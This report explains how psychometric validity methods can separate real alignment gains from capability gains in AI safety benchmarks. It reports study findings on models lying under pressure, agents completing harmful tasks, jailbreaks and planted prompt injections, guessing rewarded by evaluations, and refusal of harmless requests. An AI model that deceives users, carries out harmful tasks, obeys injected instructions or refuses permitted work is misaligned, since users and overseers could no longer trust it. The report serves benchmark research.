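# Telling alignment gains from capability gains with discriminant validity methods

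## The question and the measurement ideas behind it

Developers of AI language models publish scores on tests of honesty, of refusing harmful requests and of ethical judgement, and they often treat a higher score as evidence that a model has become safer. Whether that inference is sound depends partly on the tests' discriminant validity, psychologists' term for how well a test separates the quality it is meant to measure from other qualities. Almost any test of good behaviour also takes some skill to pass, and models keep getting more skilled, so a higher score may partly reflect greater skill.

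Suppose a developer trains a model further to make it more honest, and its score on an honesty test rises from 60 to 70 out of 100. The developer hopes that the model's disposition has changed. A disposition (many papers write "propensity") is what a model tends to do among the things it can do. Here, the change would be a weaker tendency to contradict its own answers to neutral questions.

But the model may instead have become more capable, meaning that it can do more when it tries. If the test marks every false statement as dishonest, a model that has learned more facts will score higher even if its tendency to lie is unchanged. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) criticizes truthfulness tests in general because more capable models can look more honest on them simply by knowing more. Or the model may have got better at the form of the test, for example by learning that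 the most hedged option in a multiple-choice list is usually marked correct. In humans this is called test-wiseness, which Karolinska Institutet's database of subject headings describes as skills that may raise scores but are unrelated to the trait being tested. All of these changes can happen in the same training run, so a real ten-point gain may well be a mixture of them.

The developer must decide whether to use the training on the next model, and perhaps whether to deploy this one in settings where lying would be advantageous. Only a changed disposition supports the second step. If the gain came from extra knowledge, a more knowledgeable model might have achieved it without honesty training, and this model still lies as often as before when somebody gives it a reason to. Safety scores drive leaderboards, release decisions and marketing (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026, *Item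 Response Theory for AI Safety*), and benchmarks help determine which changes to a model count as improvements (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring what Matters*). Passing off capability gains as safety gains is called safetywashing, from the title of *Safetywashing* (2024). The developer should be looking for an alignment gain, which is a change in dispositions in the intended direction, beyond what a change in competence explains.

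### The parts of a score

A simple way to lay out the rival explanations is to write a model's score as a sum:

$$X = T + C + M + E$$

$X$ is the observed score. $T$ is the trait part, the contribution of the quality the test is meant to measure, here honesty. $C$ is the competence part, the contribution of any knowledge, reading and reasoning that help a model score well. $M$ is the method part, the contribution of the test's format, such as multiple choice or free text graded by another language model. $E$ is random error.

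Textbook test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus random error. The *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines the true score as the average a test-taker would earn over an unlimited number of strictly parallel forms of the same test. Knowledge and test-wiseness help on every form, so averaging would not remove them. A "true" score on an honesty test can therefore contain a great deal besides honesty, and splitting it into $T$, $C$ and $M$ makes those other contributions explicit.

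The split goes back at least to Campbell and Fiske (1959), who in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* treat every test as a "trait-method unit", which combines some content with a measuring procedure that could also be used for other content. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, groups what this report calls $C$ and $M$ together as construct-irrelevant variance, which can raise or lower scores. Clues in the format, or material that a test-taker already knows well, make a test irrelevantly easy. Hard reading passages in a test of subject knowledge make it irrelevantly difficult for poor readers. Both effects matter for training, since a model's score can rise because it has learned the clues or because it has become better at reading the passages.

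Random error is the part of a score that comes from chance, such as which questions are on the test, which words the model happens to pick, and any inconsistency in the grader. If the test has 100 questions, each scored pass or fail, and the developer draws a fresh set each time, the difference between a 60 and a 70 has a standard error (the typical size of a chance swing) of about 6.7 points. With 1,000 questions, the standard error drops to about 2.1 points. Adding questions does not remove $C$ or $M$.

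A training run can move any of the four parts:

$$\Delta X = \Delta T + \Delta C + \Delta M + \Delta E$$

The developer sees only the left-hand side. A ten-point gain might be $10 + 0 + 0 + 0$, all of it honesty. It might also be $0 + 6 + 3 + 1$, with no gain in honesty, or $-2 + 9 + 3 + 0$, in which case the training made the model less honest. One equation with four unknowns has no unique solution, so the methods in the rest of this subject add equations by using more tests, formats and models, as well as comparison runs.

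The sum is a simplification. Knowledge and honesty partly multiply instead of adding, because a model can lie only about a matter on which it gives a settled answer when nobody is pressing it. The border between $T$ and $C$ also depends on first deciding what the test is for. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of the broader "mathematical power". Campbell and Fiske say much the same about trait and method, since one tester may want to study a habit of answering that another treats as a nuisance.

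### Correlation, reliability and factors

A benchmark, in the sense that Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adopt, is a dataset together with a rule for scoring it. Most evidence about what a benchmark measures comes from giving it and other benchmarks to many models and looking at which scores go up and down together. Here are five invented models:

| Model | Science exam | Honesty test |
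|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50 |
| 2 | 30 | 55 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 |
| 4 | 50 | 65 |
| 5 | 90 | 70 |

The Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs of scores come to a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Pearson's correlation runs from −1 to 1, and for these models it is 0.94. Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the scores, not the distances between them. With $n$ models, no ties, and $d_i$ as the difference between model $i$'s ranks on the two tests, it equals $1 - 6\sum d_i^2 / (n(n^2-1))$. Both tests put the five models in the same order, so it is exactly 1. If models 3 and 4 changed places on one test, it would fall to 0.9. Rank correlation suits benchmarks because a ten-point gap near the top of a scale seldom means the same as one near the bottom, and because a single outlier like model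 5 can't distort it much.

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that is not random error:

$$\text{reliability} = 1 - \frac{\text{error variance}}{\text{total variance}}$$

If scores across a set of models have a variance of 100 and random error contributes 20 of it, reliability is 0.8. Testers can't observe the error directly, so they estimate it, for example by measuring every model twice and correlating the two sets of scores. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, apply these methods to AI and warn that noise in either of two tests lowers the correlation between them, which cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, that ceiling is about 0.63. A low correlation between an honesty test and a science exam may therefore mean that they measure different things, or only that one of them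 is noisy. High reliability shows only that a test gives consistent scores, and the test may still measure the wrong trait.

A factor is an unobserved variable that an analyst infers from the way scores vary together. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the basic equation:

$$x = Lf + e$$

Factor analysis writes a model's benchmark scores as $x = Lf + e$, where $x$ is the list of scores, $f$ is a shorter list of the model's factor values, and $e$ is error. $L$ is a table of loadings, which set how strongly each benchmark depends on each factor. If all scores are on a common scale, two benchmarks that share a single factor, with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, will correlate at $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. An "honesty" benchmark that loads at 0.9 on a factor it shares with mathematics and science exams, and at 0.2 on a factor it shares with other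 honesty tests, mostly measures the same thing as the exams. Calling a factor "honesty" or "general ability" is an interpretation that has to be defended on grounds other than the algebra.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Convergent validity is evidence that different measures of the same trait agree. Discriminant validity is evidence that measures of different traits differ enough to tell the traits apart. Kearns uses mathematics as an example. If two benchmarks both measure mathematical skill, a model that does better than average on one should do better than average on the other. But if models' scores on the two benchmarks correlate no more strongly with each other than with scores on a geography or history quiz, they are not evidence of a separate mathematical ability, only of something like being good at benchmarks.

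Suppose a multiple-choice honesty test correlates at 0.7 with a free-text honesty test and at 0.3 with a physics exam. That pattern is encouraging. If the correlation with the physics exam were 0.75, the agreement between the honesty tests would be very weak evidence that they measure honesty, because two tests of general capability would also correlate with each other. Discriminant evidence isn't enough by itself either, since a benchmark that gave out random scores would correlate with nothing. Campbell and Fiske therefore require both convergent and discriminant evidence.

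They also insist that the agreeing measures use different methods. Two multiple-choice tests may agree because they share a trait or because they share a format, and agreement due to a shared format is a method effect. Their account therefore places reliability and validity on one continuum, from agreement between near-identical measurements to agreement between very different ones. To separate agreement due to traits from agreement due to methods, they use a multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations among several traits, each measured in several ways.

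These ideas come from the psychology of the 1950s. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl named construct validity, the broader question of whether a score reflects the unobserved quality behind it, in 1955, and the multitrait-multimethod matrix followed in 1959. Psychologists are still reworking the matrix, most recently in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*. AI researchers took up these ideas late, partly because, as *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) explains, there had until then been too few models capable of complex behaviour for factor analysis. Also in 2023, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* looked for a general ability factor of the kind psychologists find in people, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* applied Campbell's framework to personality questionnaires, and Xiao and colleagues applied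 a multitrait-multimethod table to the metrics that grade machine-written summaries. Direct applications to large collections of safety benchmarks began in 2026, with the work of Desai and colleagues and of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues.

### Judging a benchmark and judging a training method

All the correlations above are computed across models, and they help show whether a benchmark measures something other than competence. Whether a particular training method changed a disposition is a separate question, and the two are easy to confuse. In terms of the sum, judging a benchmark means working out how much of the spread in $X$ among many models comes from $T$ and how much from $C$ and $M$, while judging a training method means estimating $\Delta T$ for one model.

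Patterns between individuals don't establish what happens within one of them. *Trade-Off vs. Common Factor* uses the example of typing, where good typists are both fast and accurate, but any given typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. In *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) repeat a hypothetical case in which every cup of coffee makes its drinker more neurotic, but the people who drink the most coffee are less neurotic, perhaps because they worry less about their health. Someone who only compared people with each other would wrongly conclude that drinking coffee makes a person less neurotic.

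People can make this mistake about models in both directions. An honesty benchmark might rank fifty models almost exactly as a science exam does, yet a well-aimed training run could still raise one model's score on it by changing only the model's disposition, because the correlation only reflects how those fifty models differ. Conversely, a training run that drills the answer format can raise a score by ten points through $M$, even on a benchmark that has no correlation with capability.

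Kearns doubts that models form a population in the usual statistical sense. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal testing, new models quickly replace old ones, and model size, a design choice rather than a trait, drives scores on most tasks at once. Correlations across the fifty models describe that sample and can change with a different one.

The natural evidence for the training question is a comparison of the same model with and without the training. All four terms can still contribute to a plain before-and-after difference, which psychometricians call a gain score. A more informative comparison adds a control training run that matches the original in amount and form but leaves out the honesty content. If the control run raises the score by seven of the ten points, only the other three need the honesty content to explain them, and those three could still include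 facts or answer habits that the content happened to teach. The result is harder to interpret when the benchmark mostly tracks competence across models, because the remaining points then have more possible explanations other than honesty.

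## Defining a disposition apart from competence

A comparison with a control run can isolate an honesty gain only if researchers have defined beforehand what counts as one. They therefore start by writing down what the training should change and what it should leave unchanged. For honesty training, they might write that the model should contradict its own neutral answers less often when given a reason to lie, while its knowledge, reasoning and handling of harmful requests stay the same. *Position* (2025) recommends a similar step for AI evaluations in general, a published card whose first question is what a higher score should mean.

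*What is the alignment problem?* calls a system capable if it could do the intended task, and aligned if it does the task as well as it could. Any failure is then a capability problem, an alignment problem or both. This distinction is hard to apply because it depends on what the system could have done. For example, a customer service representative who doesn't answer a question may not know the answer, or may have orders not to give it, and the caller usually can't tell which. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully showing it. Test scores measure performance, so a low score alone doesn't prove that the model lacked competence.

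### Why more is not always better

Capabilities and dispositions also tend to affect success differently. A capability is monotonic, meaning that more of it never makes success less likely. Extra skill at arithmetic, for example, doesn't make a sum harder. Many dispositions instead work best within a certain range. An investor who is too cautious turns down good bets, and one who is too reckless accepts bad ones.

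Item response theory, a family of statistical models that give each test-taker a trait level and each question its own difficulty, has a standard formula for capability, the two-parameter logistic:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(a(\theta - b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the test-taker's capability, $b$ is the question's difficulty, and $a$ sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them. When $\theta = b$, the chance of success is one half. With $a = 1$, it rises to 0.88 when capability exceeds difficulty by 2 and to 0.98 when it exceeds it by 4. Once capability exceeds difficulty, further gains raise the chance of success by less and less, but they never lower it.

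For dispositions, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

Now $\theta$ is the model's level on a disposition such as risk aversion. The model is likely to succeed when $\theta$ is between the lower limit $b_l$ and the upper limit $b_u$, and unlikely to succeed otherwise.

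The factor $A$ corrects a flaw in the plain product, whose peak is always below 1 and falls further as the range narrows. A narrow range shouldn't make an item impossible to pass reliably. Suppose a model with a liking for red must choose the fuller of two pots. If the red pot holds \$100 and the blue one \$101, even a slight liking for red leads to failure, while a blue pot with \$200 tolerates a much stronger one. But a model that prefers blue should pass both items every time. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore steepen the curve for narrow ranges and rescale it. With $r$ as half the width of the range, they replace $a$ with $a'$ and set $A$ as follows:

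$$a' = a + e^{1/r} - 1, \qquad A = \frac{1}{\sigma(a'r)^2}$$

The chance of success is then exactly 1 in the middle of the range and about one half at either limit.

Their example for risk aversion is a choice between \$10 for certain, a 50% chance of \$30 and a 1% chance of \$500. The average payouts are \$10, \$15 and \$5, so the \$30 gamble is best for anyone trying to make the most money on average. They set the limits at −3 and 1. With $a = 1$, the formula gives:

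| Risk aversion ($\theta$) | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing well | 0.04 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.04 |

Training that moved a model from 3 to −5 would not change its score on this item, even though the model would have gone from paralysed to reckless. To estimate a model's disposition, a tester needs items with different limits, and then finds the value of $\theta$ that makes the observed pattern of passes and failures most probable.

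The capability formula is the special case in which there can't be too much of the trait. As $b_u$ goes to infinity, $a(b_u - \theta)$ does too, so the second curve goes to 1. The range becomes infinitely wide, which returns $a'$ to $a$ and takes $A$ to 1. This leaves $\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))$, the two-parameter logistic with difficulty $b_l$.

The shape of a curve therefore can't by itself show whether a test measures a capability or a disposition. For example, on a test made up only of harmful requests, a model that refuses everything gets full marks, so a tendency to refuse behaves exactly like a capability. Adding harmless requests sets an upper limit on refusing, because a model that refuses too readily fails them.

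### Pushing models in both directions

To test the formula, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues built 1,412 multiple-choice items for four dispositions: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. They kept the items easy so that wrong answers would mostly reflect bias rather than lack of skill. One item offers \$500 for certain, \$400 for certain, or a 75.2% chance of \$515. The gamble pays about \$387 on average, so only someone with a strong taste for risk would choose it, and no attitude to risk would explain choosing \$400 over \$500. To set each item's limits, they had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judge which levels of the disposition, on a written scale from −3 to +3, would still lead to the unbiased choice more than half the time.

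They ran the items on twelve models. Ten had downloadable weights and came from six families, and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. They gave each model seven graded prompts, which ranged from one extreme of a disposition through neutral to the other. The prompt for strong caution, for example, was to take the safe option unless the risky one had a massive advantage, such as more than double the expected value. If the method works, the estimated level of the disposition should follow the prompted level, and it mostly did. The correlation between the two was 0.9 or higher in 37 of the 48 pairings of a model with a disposition. Most of the exceptions concerned extraversion, where the correlation was 0.60 for GPT-4o and 0.12 for a Nemotron model.

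The small model Llama 3.2 stayed on the prudent side of the ultracrepidarianism scale even when prompted to overreach. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues couldn't tell whether it resisted the prompts or lacked the skill to follow them, so using easy items evidently doesn't entirely remove the effect of competence. Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, though, so prompt-shifted models are also useful for checking whether a test responds to the disposition it is named after.

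They then tested whether dispositions help predict success on other tasks. They took 360 questions, each with a passage, and half of the questions couldn't be answered from their passages. They trained a classifier to predict whether a given model would get each question right. One version received ratings of how much each question demanded of 18 capabilities, such as logical reasoning. Another also received the range of ultracrepidarianism that the question tolerated. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

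| Prompted level of ultracrepidarianism | Capabilities only | Plus ultracrepidarianism | Plus all four dispositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (too reticent) | 0.686 | 0.703 | 0.689 |
| 0 | 0.673 | 0.689 | 0.693 |
| +2 (overreaching) | 0.670 | 0.689 | 0.689 |

Adding the one relevant disposition improved average prediction by a little under 0.02 at every level, and the other three added little or nothing. When Romero-Alvarado and colleagues replaced each range with its midpoint, prediction got worse in all six comparisons. A midpoint of zero can mean that an item requires perfect neutrality or that the disposition doesn't matter to it, and only the width of the range distinguishes the two cases.

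They repeated the exercise on six existing benchmarks that were not designed to measure dispositions, including questions from the SAT and the LSAT. When the classifier predicted results on a benchmark it had not seen, the disposition ratings raised AUROC by 0.019 on average and helped for 10 of 12 models (p = 0.0068). When it had trained on questions from all six, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be chance.

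These gains are small, though one would not expect risk aversion to matter much on college entrance exams. The added inputs also described the questions rather than the models. The results are therefore good evidence that tasks make demands on dispositions that capability ratings miss. They are weaker evidence that a model's level on one test carries over to another, which a developer hoping to deploy an "honest" model needs to know.

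*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extended the approach from four dispositions to 28, with 8,376 items. It grouped the dispositions into survival, needs, personality, influence and values, and set the items in high-stakes areas such as financial advice and cybersecurity. Each item separates two neighbouring levels of a disposition. GPT-4o wrote the items, and GPT-5.1 rated them without seeing the intended limits. Its ratings matched both limits exactly for 30.5% of the items and were within one level on both for 83.2%. Among the dispositions with the most items, exact agreement ranged from 62.1% for cooperativeness to 6.2% for psychopathy.

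That agreement shows consistency rather than validity, because the same written scales guided both the writing and the rating. Romero and colleagues have not yet used the battery to estimate any model's dispositions. The battery has no scale for honesty or refusal, and its closest scales are ultracrepidarianism and Machiavellianism, so a developer working on honesty would have to write a new one. The scales also exclude competence by assuming a decision-maker with no relevant capability limits, an assumption the developer still has to check for a real model.

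### Writing down the expected relations

A scale with limits defines a single disposition, but discriminant validity also depends on how that disposition should relate to other traits. Psychologists call the full set of expected relations a nomological network. Cronbach and Meehl introduced this idea in the same 1955 paper as construct validity.

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that researchers should write down the network before they build the benchmark, and uses reasoning as an example. In a leading theory of human intelligence, reasoning is one of several broad abilities and is made up of narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or solving a syllogism. The theory predicts that reasoning scores will rise with working memory, and Freiesleben also expects them to be independent of emotional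 intelligence. The researcher builds tests of the narrow tasks, combines them into a reasoning score, and checks whether the correlations across models match these expectations.

If the observed correlations don't match the predicted ones, either the test or the theory is wrong, and the correlations alone aren't enough to tell which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because machine learning is only beginning to develop rigorous ways of validating benchmarks. Changing the theory is a bigger step, since it changes what "reasoning" means. This is a good reason to list the predicted correlations in advance, because someone who has already seen the results can define "honesty" to fit almost any of them.

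Freiesleben writes about capabilities, but the procedure carries over to dispositions. A developer planning honesty training might start with a list like this:

| Trait | Across models, agrees closely with | Across models, agrees much less with | After honesty training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty: keeping to its own neutral answers under pressure | Honesty tests in other formats, such as reporting its own mistakes during a task | Science exams, reasoning tests, refusal tests | Rises |
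| Refusal: declining harmful requests and fulfilling harmless ones | Refusal tests with other wordings or languages | Science exams, reasoning tests, honesty tests | Stays the same |
| Reasoning: solving unfamiliar problems from the information given | Other reasoning tests, tests of working memory | Honesty tests, refusal tests | Stays the same |

The prediction in the third column is "much less" agreement rather than zero because companies with the money to train skilled models may also spend more on safety training. That alone would produce some correlation between honesty and reasoning across released models. The last column compares a single model before and after training to catch side effects. If the model's honesty scores rise and it also begins refusing harmless requests, the training may have made it more guarded in general.

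Expectations borrowed from human psychology need particular care. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes simulations of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an authority figure orders participants to give a stranger electric shocks. Models that researchers had prompted to be highly agreeable disobeyed much earlier than models with no personality prompt, although one might expect agreeable participants to obey for longer. An analyst whose network linked agreeableness positively to obedience would have had the sign wrong and might have blamed a good test.

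### Traits partly made of competence

In the table, competence can vary while honesty and refusal stay fixed. That is doubtful for traits that are partly skills, such as refusal. If a model becomes less willing to refuse, it rejects fewer harmless requests but also complies with more harmful ones. To make fewer errors of both kinds, it usually has to get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

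Following a user's intent is harder to separate from competence. The forum post *Alignment and capabilities* argues that the distinction is fuzzy here. If alignment means doing what the user intends, and the user of a chess program intends it to win, then a program that wins more is both more capable and more aligned. In the comments, the post's author adds that GPT-4 gave answers closer to what users wanted than GPT-3 did, mainly because of more computing power. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* also treats understanding the intent behind instructions as a problem about intelligence itself. On this view, there is no separate disposition to measure, and it is a mistake to ask how much of an improvement in intent-following came from capability.

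The opposing view defines alignment by what the system is trying to do. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, imagines an assistant who buys apples believing the employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned but mistaken. Learning about the oranges would make the assistant more useful, but no more aligned. Christiano accepts that the distinction breaks down at very low levels of capability, since it may be meaningless to ask whether a system is aligned with someone it can't recognise or communicate with.

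We can't directly observe whether a language model is "trying", so applying this definition requires holding competence fixed. In the fruit example, the developer could tell the model about the preference for oranges before and after training, check each time that it can repeat the preference back, and then count how often it still buys apples when they are easier to get. A misunderstanding of the preference can't easily explain those purchases.

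The same approach works for honesty. Suppose a model can answer 50 of 100 questions correctly, and under pressure it answers 30 of those 50 truthfully. After training, it can answer 80 correctly and answers 48 of those truthfully under the same pressure. The number of truthful answers has risen by 18, but the rate among questions the model can answer is 60% both times. The cleanest comparison uses only the questions that the model could answer both before and after training, because it may be more or less likely to lie about those it has just learned to answer.

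Holding competence fixed doesn't refute the forum post. A developer may reasonably want a model that both understands people better and tries harder to help them, and may count both as success. But if the score counts both, a rise in it can't serve as evidence that the model's dispositions have improved.

Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, can be split more cleanly. According to *I-CALM* (2026), researchers now treat abstention, or declining to answer when unsure, as a capability in its own right. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues put one part of it on each side. Their 18 capabilities include recognising the limits of one's own knowledge, while the habit of answering regardless is a disposition. A simple scoring rule shows why that makes sense. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $c$ points and abstaining earns nothing, then answering pays on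 average when the probability $p$ of being right satisfies:

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −3 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If wrong answers carry no penalty, it should always guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most evaluations reward guessing, and that developers optimise models to do well on them. A model could therefore estimate its chance of being right very well and still guess. How well it makes that estimate is competence. The confidence threshold it requires before answering is a disposition, which can be too high or too low. A developer can measure competence by checking how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and then see whether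 training moved the threshold.

Disposition is hardest to separate from competence in moral judgement. *Discerning What Matters*, by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, defines moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which combines a skill with a disposition. MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that models generally outperformed non-expert humans on standard ethical vignettes, but several did significantly worse than humans when Kilov and colleagues hid the morally relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Noticing the relevant facts is part of the skill, which fits with the finding that scores on tests of moral knowledge correlate with general capability.

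A tester can hold noticing fixed by listing the relevant facts in the prompt. To test a model's disposition to act on its own judgement, a tester can compare what the model calls right when asked with what it does when doing right would mean failing the task. Weighing comes between noticing and acting, as when a model decides how much a promise should count against a small harm. A tester can't score one weighting as more competent than another without taking a side on the moral question. Training that makes a model take promises more seriously could therefore count as better judgement, a changed disposition or neither, depending on what the developer wrote down before training began.

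## How competence gets into an alignment score

Competence can affect an alignment score even when honesty or refusal is defined separately from it. It can do so in several ways, some of which inflate the scores of capable models and others the scores of weak ones. So even a benchmark that doesn't correlate with capability may contain two errors that cancel out.

### Knowing the right answer

An honesty score that rises with a model's size or training compute is the usual sign that extra knowledge is being mistaken for honesty. The MASK benchmark from Ren and colleagues is designed to avoid this confusion by comparing what a model says under pressure with its own neutral answers instead of with the truth.

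MASK has 1,500 items, each built around a proposition with a checkable answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. For a typical item, the tester takes three steps:

1. Send the model a pressure prompt, which gives it a reason to state something false, and record its statement, $S$. The prompt might call for invented statistics, or ask the model to continue a draft that already contains a falsehood.
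2. Ask about the proposition neutrally, three times, and add two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no matter. If the answers are consistent, treat them as the model's belief, $B$. If not, record that it has no belief.
3. Have a model judge (another language model that does the grading) turn each response into a definite answer, and let a program compare them. The model lied if $S \neq B$. It is accurate if $B$ matches the truth.

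A model that holds a false belief and repeats it under pressure is therefore honest but inaccurate. Noncommittal replies count as evasion, not lying. In one group of items, the prompt supplies the facts, so the tester can skip the belief questions, and ignorance can't explain a false answer.

Two checks suggest that the procedure mostly catches real lies. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated verdict on 86.4% of them. They also followed up GPT-4o's answers with a question designed to remove the pressure, and its admission or denial of lying matched the benchmark's label in 83.6% of cases.

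MASK tested 30 models, the newest from early 2025. GPT-4o's beliefs were correct on 78.6% of items, yet it lied on 44.5%. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of +0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with the honesty score. These results don't support the conclusion that scale makes models more honest, which anyone using accuracy to measure honesty would have reached.

It doesn't follow that scale makes models less honest. The honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so evading the question and having no belief both count in a model's favour. The full results show how much this matters (the "neither" column and the last column are calculated from them):

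| Model | Accurate | Told the truth under pressure | Lied | Neither | Honesty score | Lies as a share of clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0% | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 49% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2% | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5% | 67% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, has the best honesty score of the models tested, probably because it rarely had a stable belief to contradict. When it did give a clear answer, it lied about half the time. To address this problem, Ren and colleagues repeated the analysis without the items on which a model had no belief. The negative correlation between honesty and compute got weaker, and it disappeared on a stricter measure that counts a lie if the model lies in any of ten attempts. There is therefore good evidence that scale did not improve honesty, but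 only weak evidence that it made models less honest.

Using only clear answers, as in the last column, leaves out evasion, which may itself be a disposition. A developer might reasonably prefer a model that evades to one that lies. It is safer to report truthful answers, lies, evasions and missing beliefs separately.

### Failing at the harmful task

Clumsiness distorts a count of harmful actions in the same way that ignorance distorts a count of lies. An agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or an email program. If a tester scores safety by how rarely an agent completes harmful tasks, an agent that tries and fails looks as safe as one that refuses, so the score favours weak models. In the sum $X = T + C + M + E$, the competence part now has a negative sign. Training that damages a model's tool use can then look like an alignment gain, and improved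 skill can hide a real rise in refusals.

Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), in *AgentHarm*, built 110 harmful tasks, expanded to 440 by varying the wording, and wrote a harmless twin for each. The harm score is the average share of a task's grading criteria that the agent meets. They also recorded refusals separately, which makes it possible to see why a harm score is low:

| Model | Harm score | Refusals | Harm score on tasks not refused | Score on harmless twins |
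|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.2% | 0.8% | 62.7% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5% | 22.0% | 77.5% | 79.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.1% | 93.9% | 40.6% | 42.7% |

The first two models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, look equally dangerous for different reasons. GPT-4o mini refused more than a fifth of the tasks but did the rest better, while GPT-3.5 Turbo refused almost none and made more mistakes. Compared with the larger GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo more often made up the inputs to its tools, ran dependent steps in parallel, or made a single call when the task needed several.

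Small models can look safe for reasons other than incompetence. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audited four agent-safety benchmarks, and Llama 3.1 8B had the highest AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models compared. The paper does not attribute this score to weak tool use, and notes only that AgentHarm counts a failed harmful attempt as safe. Results from 2024 point mainly to refusals as the explanation, though limited skill would still have reduced the harm. When Andriushchenko and colleagues used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals, Llama 3.1 8B refused only 33.3% of tasks, but its harm score rose no higher than 27.5%.

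Invalid output raises the same problem. One of the audited benchmarks, InjecAgent, tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions planted in the data that its tools return. Llama 3.1 8B produced valid output on only 116 of 300 items and resisted the planted instructions on 31.9% of those. Its score over all 300 items is 12.3% if invalid output counts as a successful attack and 73.7% if it counts as safe. The second score is higher than the 71.3% scored by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which produced valid output on 297 items. More capable models also tended to produce valid output more often (a rank correlation of +0.55), so excluding the invalid items isn't neutral either.

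One remedy is to count only the tasks that an agent can do. Tur, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *SafeArena*, wrote 250 pairs of harmful and safe web tasks that call for similar skills. Write $R(S_i)=1$ if the agent completes safe task $i$ and $R(H_i)=1$ if it completes the harmful twin, and 0 otherwise. Their normalized safety score is:

$$\text{NSS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i R(S_i)\,R(H_i)}{\sum_i R(S_i)}$$

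This measure is the share of the agent's completed safe tasks whose harmful counterparts it didn't complete. Tur and colleagues also had judges classify each run on a harmful task as an immediate refusal, a later refusal, a failed attempt or a completion.

| Agent | Refused | Normalized safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30.0% | 35.7% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 11.4% | 34.0% |
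| GPT-4o | 31.4% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.7% | 21.5% |

The score removes much, but not all, of the effect of skill. Qwen2-VL refused almost nothing, so a pure measure of disposition would put it near zero, but it scores 21.5%, probably because agents are unreliable. An agent that never refuses, and that completes 80% of the harmful twins of the safe tasks it completed, will score 20% without any reluctance to do harm. The same effect may explain why Llama 3.2 90B scores higher than GPT-4o, which refused nearly three times as often. Researchers could measure how much of the score comes from unreliability by giving each safe task a second safe twin.

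Another remedy is to give every model the skill the test requires. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave agents two simulated tools for finishing the same task, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbade the harmful tool and explained its consequences. The safe tool always returned an error, and the agent received increasingly insistent messages urging it to finish. The harmful tool needed no inputs, so even a weak agent could use it. The score is the share of scenarios in which the agent used the harmful tool at least once.

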